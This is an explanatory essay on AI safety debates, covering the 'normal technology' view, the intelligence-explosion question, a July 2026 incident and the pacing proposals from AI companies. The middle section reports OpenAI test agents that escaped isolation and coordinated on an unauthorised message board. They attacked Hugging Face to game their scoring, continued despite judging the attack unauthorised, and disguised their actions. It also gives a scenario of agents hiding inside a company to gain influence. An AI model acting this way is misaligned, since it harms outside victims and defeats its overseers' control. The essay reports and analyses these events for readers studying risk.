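The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present the most developed alternative to planning for superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but nobody treats as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

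They favour ordinary safeguards, such as giving a system access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and keeping a reliable way to shut it down. They also want society to be able to withstand an attack or failure, whatever its cause. For example, a model asked to write a polite email about an unpaid invoice can't distinguish an accountant from a fraudster, but a mail filter can detect that the email went to 50,000 strangers. So it often makes more sense to strengthen the filter than to restrict the model.

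Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, as some plans for superintelligence would require. They argue that this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If they are right about how AI will develop, such plans could do more harm than the danger they are meant to prevent.

Building resilience doesn't require agreement on a forecast, because safer software and better monitoring are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. But it only works if defenders can keep up, and the backlog of unfixed software flaws found by AI is a discouraging sign. The safeguards also have to work against the AI system they are meant to control, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable.

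Almost every discussion of AI safety that Noah Smith comes across in San Francisco is about whether AI will soon improve itself explosively, and whether companies should slow down to prevent it. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, suspects that this is the wrong question to focus on. One problem is that people can mistake evidence against an explosion for evidence that nobody needs to worry about control. Smith cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which would make an explosion less likely. But a system that improved steadily for fifteen years could end up just as hard to control as one that improved in a single year, and as Smith argued in his earlier essay, it could be dangerous while still being worse than people at some things. Slower progress would, however,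 give people longer to prepare and to learn from mistakes.

### The break-in of July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the most serious known case of AI agents acting outside their developers' control. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public models have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

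Two METR employees and a contractor for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face over six days, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

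The agents did all this for a test score. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had a way to cheat, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so they gained nothing from the attack. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued anyway.

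Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She had not expected so many agents to cooperate, some to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, or a few to disguise what they were doing in their records. She describes how a later group might hide inside an AI company, bring newer models into the group, and gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. However, she expects only that agents will be *capable* of the first step, a lasting hidden presence in a company, within about six months of August 2026. The later steps depend on people noticing nothing for a long time.

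Several other commentators saw an ordinary failure. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls it a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* criticizes inflated claims. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident that a complicated, tightly connected system will produce sooner or later. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, was puzzled that OpenAI hadn't noticed what was happening.

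OpenAI's timeline strongly supports these critics. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know how significant this was, and the company resumed the tests. It didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July. A reader of Cotra's post reasonably asked why OpenAI hadn't simply used computers with no outside connection.

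But poor isolation does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the problem continued after repairs. OpenAI rebuilt the affected software in early July, but the agents soon had a new message board. In September, after the company had announced stronger safeguards, another agent escaped from a closed training environment. Constantin reports that OpenAI then paused training and testing of its most capable models.

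Research on training suggests why repairs may not be enough. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that the training had reinforced elaborate forms of cheating, which became more common as the run went on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. A model that follows its grader in this way behaves well only as long as good behaviour earns a high score.

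The incident was both an engineering failure and a failure of control, because people could not direct the agents and took many days to stop them. But the agents were not superintelligent. They misjudged the scoring program, got in each other's way and left a great deal of evidence behind. It is worrying that agents with such obvious limits got so far. It also means that loss of control over AI, unlike overpopulation on Mars, is something researchers can study now, while the damage is still small.

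### What the companies propose

Amodei called for slower progress in September, worried that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

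In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks AI can be built safely. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment, according to Landymore.

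On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become, regardless of how fast it develops. They say in OpenAI's statement that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not say what would happen to a company that crossed it. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

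Any such limit needs a measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity and published the company's own figures, although competitors can use them to see how far OpenAI has got. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one such measure.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, is an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

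The last problem is serious, because developers calculate perplexity before reinforcement learning begins. A company that had reached the limit could keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its perplexity score. Models also learn to seek reward during reinforcement learning, so a badly designed limit could encourage the sort of behaviour that led to the July break-in.

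In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Among models whose parameters anyone can download, newer ones with the same perplexity as older ones still improved about 52% as fast as the best models did overall, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, a year's worth of progress would take about 1.9 years under the limit, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov stresses that it may not be. Companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else, so the real delay could easily be shorter.

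Some people who are very worried about superintelligence find the proposals inadequate for a different reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, praises OpenAI for wanting people to keep control, but points out that refusing to hand the future over to AI is not a plan for preventing that outcome. Even a well-aligned superintelligence would create strong pressure to let it make more and more decisions.

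### Whose interests the talk serves

Suspicion is reasonable when companies warn about their own products. In 2023 Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of human extinction to bring about licensing rules that would hold back open-source competitors (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023). O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Karpf doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

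The suspicion is more justified as a criticism of particular proposals than as an explanation of where the worry came from. Alan Turing wrote in the early 1950s that we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and Good raised the problem in 1965, long before any AI companies could profit from it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton answered Ng by pointing out that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat.

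We can ask who would gain from a particular proposal. A fixed limit on ability hurts the leading company most, because it has to stop first while its rivals catch up. A limit on the rate of progress hurts the leader less, since everyone slows down and the order stays the same. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, was ahead, proposed limiting the rate and wrote that this would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". OpenAI, which Karpf thought was losing to Anthropic, proposed limits on ability. Each company proposed the kind of rule that would suit it better, though both could be sincere.
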